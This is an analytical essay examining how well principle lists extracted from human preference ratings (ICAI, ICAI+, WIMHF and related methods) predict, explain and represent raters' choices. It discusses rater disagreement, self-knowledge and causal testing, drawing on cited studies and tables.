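Much of the published evidence doesn't meet the first premise. Findeis and colleagues wrote a list of principles for one Chatbot Arena user from 12 recorded choices and tested it on the same 12. GPT-4o matched 83% of the choices without the list and 93% with it, a gain of about one choice. They accept such tests when there are too few ratings to split between writing the list and testing it, because they want to explain those particular ratings.

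Results on the extraction pairs can also be misleading about which executor is better. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote among ICAI principles matched 69.5% of the training choices, and a language-model executor matched 66.4%. On test pairs, the vote fell to 60.7% and the language model to 64.5%.

### Planted principles

Synthetic ratings offer the most direct check, because the researcher knows the rules behind them. Findeis and colleagues used three sets of 30 pairs: one about pets, colours and ice cream, one that favours truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a reversed version of the second. GPT-3.5-Turbo predicted the ratings with and without an extracted list of five principles:

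| Ratings | Accuracy without a list | Accuracy with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary preferences | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84% |

These figures are averages over six runs, and the principles were again tested on the pairs they were extracted from. A small reward model trained on each of the three sets scored 100% every time, which shows how easy it is to fit 30 pairs the model has already seen. Five short principles can hold far fewer memorised answers than a reward model can, so the list's results are more impressive.

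The paper says that one planted rule was to prefer green to blue, but two principles in the highest-scoring list favour blue. That list matched 29 of the 30 choices. Ten of the pairs were about colour, so a list favouring the wrong colour should have missed most of those ten. It is therefore probable that the ratings favoured blue and the paper misstates the rule. If so, ICAI recovered the rule that was in the data.

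The synthetic sets are much simpler than real ratings. Each rule decided ten pairs by itself, no two rules conflicted, and no rater made an exception. The sets show that ICAI can recover a few clear rules, but not that it can separate a mixture of competing ones.

### Why reversed ratings are a harder test

A language model can predict ordinary ratings well without using the list, because developers have already trained it on human preferences. On ordinary AlpacaEval ratings, GPT-4o matched 72.6% of new choices without a list and 68.5% with one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the list made GPT-4o focus on a few principles when it would otherwise have made a more nuanced judgment. GPT-4o might have scored about as well with a list of irrelevant principles, provided it mostly ignored them.

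Reversing the ratings removes this advantage, since a model that follows its own preferences will then be wrong more often than right. It can do better only if it gets useful information from the list. When the researchers used all 648 AlpacaEval pairs, half for extraction and half for testing, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed choices without a list and 61% with one. That is about 90 more of the 324 test pairs, far too many to be due to chance.

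The test is still less demanding than it looks. A model that is right 34% of the time on reversed ratings would be right 66% of the time if someone inverted its answers. The instruction "choose the response you think is worse" would therefore beat the extracted lists if the model followed it perfectly.

The lists may work partly by giving that instruction indirectly. One of them includes principles favouring responses that contain "incorrect or nonsensical logic" and lack detailed achievements. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such principles may produce an "opposite persona", which contradicts the model's usual preferences even on pairs the principles don't cover. In that case, the executor infers from the list that the raters' standards are the reverse of its own, and most of the standards it applies are its own, reversed.

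Swapping lists between groups of raters tests the details better, because inverting the model's preferences can't fit both groups. The researchers did this with their two PRISM groups, telling GPT-4o to choose at random if no principle applied and not to follow its own opinion:

| Ratings to predict | No list | First group's list | Second group's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's | 58% | 77% | 50% |
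| Second group's | 57% | 38% | 61% |

The first group's list, which favours brevity, improved predictions of that group's ratings but made predictions of the second group's ratings worse than guessing, so the content of the list clearly mattered. The second group's list predicted its own group's ratings hardly better than no list did. Both lists were tested on their own group with the extraction pairs. The researchers had also chosen the groups for their unusual opinions of particular models, so the contrast between two ordinary groups of raters would probably be smaller.

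### WIMHF's predictions

WIMHF avoids the problem of an opinionated executor because it uses a regression with visible weights to turn its features into predictions. Movva and colleagues evaluate these predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a model separates two kinds of case. Suppose we draw one pair of responses at random from those where the rater chose the first response, and another from those where the rater chose the second. AUC is the probability that the model gives the first response a higher chance of winning in the former pair than in the latter, with ties counting as half.

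Suppose the model gives the first response chances of winning of 0.80 and 0.55 in two pairs it won, and 0.60 and 0.30 in two pairs it lost. Of the four comparisons between a win and a loss, the win has the higher chance in three, so AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.67 doesn't mean the model predicts 67% of choices correctly, so the figures below aren't comparable with ICAI's accuracy.

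Averaged over five datasets, WIMHF's features reached an AUC of 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of ratings reached 0.766:

| Dataset | WIMHF | Reward model | WIMHF's share of the gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit comments | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

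On LMArena, about four active features per pair of responses predict raters' choices almost as well as a reward model with three billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the features do little better than guessing, while the reward model does much better. A developer could reasonably use the features to summarize the predictable preferences in LMArena, but the features would miss most of those in HH-RLHF.

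Much of the shortfall on HH-RLHF comes from the embeddings rather than the sparse autoencoder. A regression on all 1,536 embedding numbers scored only 0.647 there and achieved about half of the reward model's gain over guessing. Across the five datasets, the sparse autoencoder's features kept 84% of the embeddings' gain.

These results support only the numerical features, since the regression never uses the sentences that describe them.

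### The ceiling set by disagreement among raters

Neither a list nor a reward model can predict every choice, because raters disagree. If 70% of raters would choose response A in some pair, the best prediction is A, and it will be wrong for 30% of them. In general, if p is the share of raters who would choose A, the highest achievable accuracy on that pair is the larger of p and 1 − p. The highest achievable accuracy on a dataset is the average of this figure over its pairs.

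Suppose raters split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half. The ceiling on accuracy is then 75%. An executor that is right 65% of the time has gained 15 of the 25 percentage points available above guessing, which is respectable. With a ceiling of 95%, the same 15 points would be only a third of the possible gain.

The ceiling also depends on how researchers combine ratings. Each AlpacaEval pair has ratings from four people, and Findeis and colleagues used the majority choice, breaking ties at random. If 70% of all raters prefer A, a panel of four will produce the label A about 78% of the time, including ties broken in A's favor. Combining ratings therefore makes the labels more predictable than one person's choice. But the random tie-breaks remain unpredictable, so if a fifth of the pairs had tied, someone who knew all four ratings in every pair could still predict only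 90% of the labels.

Movva and colleagues use their reward model to estimate the best achievable performance. A larger version, with eight billion parameters, was hardly more accurate on Community Alignment (68.7% against 68.6%), which suggests that size wasn't the main limit. But a better model might find patterns that both versions missed, so the best achievable performance could be higher than they estimate. Researchers could estimate it more directly by having several people rate the same pairs.

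Some disagreement among raters can be predicted from their individual preferences. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of a rater's conversations to learn whether that person preferred paragraphs or lists. Adjusting for that preference raised AUC on the rater's other conversations by up to 1.1%. Even a perfectly accurate description of the average rater can't account for such differences, so it would mispredict many people's choices.

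### How much of the accuracy belongs to the executor

Clifford and colleagues tested the second premise by giving the same principles to different executors. With ICAI principles, the language model and the majority vote made the same prediction on only 73.4% of test pairs. Since there are just two possible predictions, exactly one executor is right whenever they differ. Combining this with their accuracies of 64.5% and 60.7% gives the following breakdown, with the same calculation for ICAI+:

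| Outcome on test pairs | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Both executors right | 49% | 54% |
| Only the language model right | 15% | 11% |
| Only the majority vote right | 11% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 24% | 24% |

With ICAI, about a quarter of all predictions depended on the choice of executor. The language model was correct in 57% of these cases, so whatever it added to the written principles helped more often than it hurt but was far from reliable.

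An example with three published principles shows how the disagreements can arise. A user asks for three tips on descaling a kettle. Response A gives five tips in a numbered list, with exact quantities of vinegar. Response B gives three tips in a short paragraph, without quantities.

| Principle (shortened) | Vote |
|---|---|
| "precisely follows quantitative constraints" | B |
| "offers precise measurements and clear instructions" | A |
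| "uses formatting like bullet points and numbered steps" | A |

A majority vote predicts A by two votes to one. A language model might predict B because the user asked for three tips and the model ranks an explicit request above layout. If the rater chose B, the prediction counts as correct, but the list doesn't include the ranking that produced it. The first principle also has an exception for responses that omit key elements, so another model could classify the quantities as a key element and predict A.

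Clifford and colleagues conclude that "some of the accuracy belongs to the judge's implicit policy", and the results from their other executors support this. The executors that use only the votes agreed with one another on 74% to 84% of test pairs, but with the language model on only 67% to 73%. The prompt also leaves room for the model's own opinion, because the model must choose which response is "better overall" based on the principles and has no instruction for pairs where none applies. The majority vote has no such opinion and settles ties by always picking the first response, which is right half the time because every pair appears in both orders.

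The lack of a rule for combining principles does not explain all of the disagreement. Models often contradict their own votes, so a language model that reads the responses again could disagree with the majority vote even if the list ranked every principle.

How much the executor contributes is unknown, because the study doesn't report how well the same models predict the choices without a list. The contribution could be large, since GPT-4o did better without a list in the earlier AlpacaEval experiment. A list's benefit also varies between executors. Findeis and colleagues gave three models the same list from the reversed ratings. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 70%, Claude 3 Opus's from 24% to 59%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 37% to 60%.

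### What changes with ICAI+

The refined principles of ICAI+ brought the two executors closer together. Agreement between them rose to 78.4%, and their test accuracies were 65.5% for the language model and 64.6% for the majority vote. Most of the vote's improvement came from pairs that both executors now predicted correctly, while the share that both got wrong stayed at 24%. Rewriting the principles seems to have helped, in addition to removing weak candidates. Clifford and colleagues compared votes by ten principles that had passed the same filter, and found that votes by rewritten principles were more accurate.

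They interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the ICAI lists partly caused the vote's poor performance. With better principles, a developer can use a transparent executor and lose little accuracy. This is useful in practice because anyone can see which votes produced a prediction.

Part of the convergence may come from how broad the principles are. One ICAI+ principle favours the response with "the most correct and complete essential information", and voting on it is close to judging which response is better overall. If several principles are this broad, their votes will tend to agree with the language model's verdict because the same model casts the votes. Its own preferences would then affect the votes instead of the final decision, and the higher agreement wouldn't mean that the list describes the raters more precisely.

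Testing the lists on reversed ratings would help distinguish these explanations. So would a majority vote among people who had read the principles but had no part in the original ratings.

### Good principles and good lists

Coverage and accuracy measured one principle at a time are poor guides to how well a whole list predicts. The ICAI+ principles that Clifford and colleagues selected applied to about three times as many test pairs as the ICAI principles, and their mean accuracy where they applied was slightly higher (about 62% against 60%), but the language-model executor gained only one percentage point from using them.

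One reason is that how much a principle improves the predictions depends on which mistakes the others make. If three principles apply to the same three pairs and each is wrong on a different pair, each is right only 67% of the time, but the majority is right on every pair. If three other principles are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 80% of the time. The list with the more accurate principles therefore predicts the ratings less accurately.

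Clifford and colleagues replaced ICAI's ranking with a rule that selects principles that correct each other's errors. This raised the majority vote's accuracy on training pairs from 66.8% to 70.5%. The advantage disappeared on test pairs, where the new rule gave 61.5% and the original ranking 62.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Principles that happen to correct each other on several hundred pairs may not do so on the next few hundred.

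A developer could instead remove one principle at a time and see whether accuracy on new pairs falls. A fall would show that the executor had been using the principle. Accuracy might stay the same even if the executor had been using it, because a near-duplicate among the remaining principles could lead to the same predictions.

### Predicting choices without knowing the reasons

The third premise fails if features that didn't drive the choices can still predict them. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student chose Brown for its small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both as equally plausible reasons. If the colleges with small classes in a dataset also tended to come first alphabetically, the rule "choose the college that comes first in the alphabet" would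 predict new choices well too. For the same reason, different lists of principles can predict the ratings equally well.

A method that does not search for raters' reasons can predict their preferences about as well as features chosen by experts. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 preferred responses from each of two datasets and had GPT-4o describe how each differed from five other texts. They kept the descriptions that most helped a second model reproduce the responses. They never compared a preferred response with its rejected alternative during this selection.

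GPT-4 then scored responses from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a regression used the ratings to learn how much weight to give each score. The researchers compared the results with 14 features that experts had written for predicting preferences:

| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | Reddit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 14 selected automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 selected automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

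Fourteen automatic features were enough to match the experts on Reddit, but HH-RLHF required more. If the features describe the responses in reasonably varied ways, a regression can find weights that predict the raters' choices, even though nobody selected them as reasons for those choices. Accuracy at this level is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature mattered to the raters.

Predicting the ratings is still some evidence that the principles are right, because arbitrary features do worse. In experiments on both moral dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that their named dimensions predicted people's choices significantly better than random directions in the same embedding space. Studies of principle lists could include a similar control by giving the executor a list extracted from unrelated ratings, and could also test it with no list.

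Prediction is more useful for rejecting principles than for confirming them. If careful coders apply a widely applicable principle to a thousand new pairs and their votes match the raters' choices no better than guessing, the principle describes those raters poorly as a group. Some raters may still follow it, since others with the opposite preference could cancel them out.

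## Whether the raters acted on the principles

A principle can predict choices on new pairs without having been anyone's reason for choosing. Someone who says that a principle "explains" the ratings could mean any of three things:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Raters tended to choose the responses that the principle favours | Votes that match the choices on new pairs |
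| Cause | Changing only this feature of a response would have changed some of the choices | Experiments that change the feature and nothing else |
| Endorsement | Raters would accept the principle as a fair statement of what they want | Raters' own answers when asked |

A feature can predict raters' choices without having influenced them. In Community Alignment, the sustainability feature lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. The correlation is strong, but Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure any of their features affected the raters. They print three pairs in which the response about sustainability lost. In one, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning response suggests a black tuxedo, and the losing one recommends renting or thrift shopping. In another, a beginner asks for help building a website, and the losing response starts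 with the environmental impact of web hosting.

If the raters were objecting to irrelevance, as Movva and colleagues think, a digression on any other subject might have done just as badly, and few raters would endorse a rule against mentioning sustainability. But irrelevance probably isn't the whole explanation. In the third pair, the user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and the losing response names environmental concerns, which is at least an answer. The effect also varied significantly with raters' politics and country, whereas an irrelevant answer should annoy everyone about equally. (Raters with different politics may also have asked different questions, so relevance could have varied too.)

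The correlation alone is enough to worry a developer who plans to train a model on these ratings, but someone who wants to report what the raters value needs evidence that the principles caused the ratings or that the raters endorse those principles.

### Comparing features with written explanations

Some Community Alignment raters wrote explanations for their choices, which offer some evidence about their reasons. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with WIMHF's features. It matched 60.4% of them to at least one of the four features active in the response pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

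The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but 60.4% overstates the agreement. If a third of the explanations with no real match still matched something by luck, only about 41% of all the explanations would have real matches, since 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.33 is roughly 0.60. Even 41% could be too high if broad features, such as giving "concrete, practical suggestions", are active more often and easier to match.

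The model ignored direction, so a match shows only that the rater mentioned the topic. Many of the matches probably agree in direction. For example, one rater chose a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the matching feature was a list format. But a complaint about lists would also have counted as a match.

In one of the published non-matches, a rater chose a restaurant recommendation in Barcelona and gave the organic, locally sourced and sustainable ingredients as the reason. This is only one rater, but the example fits the view that raters objected to sustainability mainly where it was irrelevant.

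### How well people know their own reasons

Written explanations are an imperfect standard because people can be wrong about why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 demonstration by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they gave reasons based on differences they thought they had seen. A researcher who relied on these explanations would have attributed the choices to quality, though position caused many of them.

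Wu tested whether people who rate chatbot responses would notice if someone switched their choice. Fifty participants read pairs of responses, picked the better one in each pair, and explained the choice on a separate page. On four of each participant's trials, that page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

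Some participants then defended the response they had rejected. One had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by referring to the planet Venus. The page instead displayed the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment shows that people can write a plausible justification for a choice they didn't make, but not that their explanations are usually false. The page displayed only one response, so participants had to remember the other, and some of their justifications still drew on the response they had originally chosen. Many of the pairs may also have been hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. People with a strong preference might have noticed more of the switches.

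In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. At the end, participants scored how much each characteristic had influenced them, and the researchers compared these scores with the weights in a model fitted to each person's choices.

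According to the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), the mismatch was greatest among the people who answered most consistently. Their choices depended on only a few characteristics, but they said more were important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and the researchers found no such difference when participants ranked the characteristics or described their strategy in words. The fitted weights are an imperfect guide to people's reasons, because a characteristic that someone uses only to settle close cases would receive little weight.

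Wu recommends asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, which could reduce the risk of after-the-fact justification. But writing down criteria may change the choices, and the ratings would then no longer represent how people judge responses when nobody asks for reasons.

### Building principles from stated reasons

If raters have already written explanations, a discoverer can use them instead of guessing. *Beyond Preferences* supports this with an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people explained their ratings. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The rater preferred the other response, which is longer and names the two words it doesn't understand. The rater wrote that the first response seemed "a little snarky" and dismissive, but a discoverer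 without that explanation would probably infer that the rater wanted more detail.

Grounded Constitutional AI, the method in this paper, uses a language model to turn each written reason into a general principle. It groups similar principles, summarises the five most central ones in each group, and ranks the summaries by how well they predict the ratings. This produces half of the final list. The other half comes from the survey that accompanied PRISM, where people described how AI systems should behave in general. The researchers added these statements because raters seldom mention values that current models already respect, such as not being abusive, when they never see a response that violates them.

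In an evaluation of the method, 51 people compared its list of ten principles with a list of ten generated by ICAI. Of these, 41 said they would personally prefer the method's list and 10 chose ICAI's. On moral grounding, 43 favoured the method's list, 2 favoured ICAI's and 6 saw no difference.

These results don't show that using written reasons produces a more accurate account of the raters. The 51 people hadn't made the original ratings, so they could only say which list they liked, not which one described the raters' reasons. Much of the grounded list's advantage probably came from the survey statements. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from participants who preferred that list, and those subjects are rare in the HelpSteer2 explanations. Words related to fairness appear in 0.7% of the explanations, compared with 11.5% of the survey statements. A third list,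 built only from the written reasons, would have separated their effect from that of the survey statements.

The preference also disappeared when another 50 participants rated the principles one at a time. They rated principles from both lists almost equally, and ICAI's somewhat higher on fairness. People who read a whole list can see what it omits. ICAI's ten principles, for example, are all about clear, detailed and relevant answers, and none is about harm.

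### Asking raters whether they recognise the principles

Member checking would test endorsement more directly, because the raters would read the principles and say whether each one described how they chose.

The method has well-known problems. People may agree with a statement to be polite or because it flatters them, so raters would probably endorse "select the more accurate response" even if no one had checked the facts. Each rater can also speak only for their own choices, while a principle summarises the choices of hundreds of people. Reflexive researchers have the more basic objection that an analyst may see something in the data that participants don't, and that it isn't wrong just because they don't recognise it. That objection is weaker here because a principle list is supposed to report the raters' own standards.

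Researchers could check for automatic agreement by mixing in decoys, such as principles extracted from a different group's ratings or principles that favour the opposite response. If raters accepted the decoys as readily as the real principles, their agreement would be little evidence that they had acted on the real ones.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments that come close to member checking, though they concerned moral dilemmas and films. Participants corrected the inferences a program drew from their choices. Some could only keep or remove each inference, while others could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". At the end, participants compared a summary of their preferences that used their corrections with one based on their choices alone.

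| Task and type of correction | Change in accuracy on other choices (percentage points) | Average preference for the corrected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

A positive number in the last column means that participants preferred the summary with their corrections, which they did in all four cases. Keeping or removing inferences about films didn't improve the predictions, but people still clearly preferred the resulting summary. One possible reason is that the summary repeated what they had just told the program. Another is that people's idea of their own taste differs from what they pick. For example, someone might say they love serious dramas but usually watch comedies.

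Raters' endorsement of a principle is therefore poor evidence that it drove their choices, but the endorsement can still matter in itself. If raters reject a principle that predicts their choices well, a developer has good reason not to train a model to follow it.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to test whether a feature affects raters' choices is to give them two versions of a response that differ only in that feature. If they consistently choose the more polite version, politeness affects their choices, whatever they say about it. The stockings demonstration used this method, with pairs of stockings that differed only in position.

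Changing only one feature of a text is hard, because a language model asked to make a response politer may also correct its grammar or soften its claims. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to correct for this when studying reward models. A language model writes an impolite version of a polite response, then rewrites that version to be polite again. The researchers compare these two rewrites and leave out the original. Since both have been through the language model, accidental changes such as better grammar should largely cancel out.

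The same comparison would work with human raters and could help settle the question about sustainability. Researchers could add an irrelevant sentence about sustainability to one copy of a complete answer and an equally irrelevant one about local history to another. If raters disliked both equally, irrelevance would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with questions where sustainability matters would show whether raters object to the subject itself.

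In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a similar test with people to see whether human ratings could explain why chatbots overuse certain words. They compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training on human preferences, and listed the words that the later version used more often, such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They then generated many summaries, each about 100 words long, of the same scientific papers. For each of 30 papers, they paired a summary containing many of the listed words with one containing few.

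The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in lower-income countries. After excluding careless responses, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the summary with more of the listed words. An effect this small would be almost impossible to notice in one person's choices, although training on very many ratings could amplify it. Few raters seem likely to endorse the principle "select the summary that contains the word 'nuanced'".

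Juzek and Ward's study is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation in ordinary ratings, because they kept the length and subject of the summaries nearly constant. It is weaker evidence than a controlled edit would give, because they selected the summaries from a large pool instead of changing the words in one text. Summaries with more of the listed words may also have differed in other ways, such as sounding more fluent.

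If every rating were independent, researchers would need about 3,400 ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a 52.4% preference, but only about 200 for a principle that raters follow 60% of the time. A developer could therefore test the few principles that matter most. Some principles can't be tested this way. For example, nobody can make a story's ending more "meaningful" without changing the rest of the story.

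### Differences among raters

An experiment on a whole group of raters measures an average effect, which may not hold for each individual. The estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists comes from a model in which each rater has a separate coefficient for that feature. Movva and colleagues assume that these coefficients follow a bell curve. Its mean is −0.37, so raters generally dislike paragraphs, but its standard deviation is 0.42, so nearly a fifth of the curve lies above zero.

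For sustainability, which has an average of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, the same calculation implies that about 10% of raters would favour responses that emphasise it. Both percentages depend on the assumed bell curve and aren't counts of actual people. Part of the variation is related to demographics, since the preference for paragraphs differed significantly with age, education and gender.

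Findeis and colleagues addressed such differences by extracting a separate list of principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users. Each list improved predictions for its own user but didn't transfer well to the other. The researchers picked two people with different preferences and had only 9 choices from one and 12 from the other. The example therefore shows that separate lists are possible, but not how often they are needed.

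Each principle on a list may have wide support even if few raters agree with all of them. Suppose a list has ten principles, and 82% of raters agree with each one, independently of the others. Only about 14% of raters would agree with all ten (0.82¹⁰). Real preferences are seldom independent, so the true share could be higher, but it can still easily be small.

### Changes over time

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. Keswani and colleagues designed their kidney study to measure this. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to these comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

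Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate decision rule to each person's choices in each session. Rules from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty choices are few for estimating a rule's eight weights, so someone who answers erratically will seem to change rules even if their priorities stay the same. Erratic answers can't easily explain why agreement fell as the gap grew, so some people's priorities probably did shift.

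The 147 people with the most stable answers and rules came to rely more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. Another 153 people had unstable answers and rules, and the weights they gave to different characteristics changed considerably. A model trained on a person's own choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group than for the stable one.

A person who comes to rely on fewer characteristics may be getting tired or may have worked out what matters. Keswani and colleagues point out that the person's choices alone can't show which, and that a developer should want to follow the change only if the person has worked out what matters. Kidney allocation is a harder and more serious decision than picking a chatbot response, so the rates may not carry over. Most preference datasets can't be used to calculate their own rates because raters don't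 judge the same pair twice.

### What one list for all raters describes

A single list of principles describes the average tendency in the raters' choices among the responses they saw, at the time they saw them. Raters who contributed more ratings usually have more influence on the list. Findeis and colleagues accept a similar limit for ICAI. They say it can provide information about a particular dataset but not about the raters' reasoning more broadly.

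Researchers should word their findings to match what the ratings can support. The ratings can support "In this dataset, raters chose the response with a numbered list 72% of the time." "People value numbered lists" also implies that the lists caused the choices, that most raters share the preference and that they would stand by it, all of which need separate evidence. Where a dataset identifies its raters, researchers could also publish the estimated share who lean the other way on each principle, so that readers don't assume every rater shares the majority's preference.
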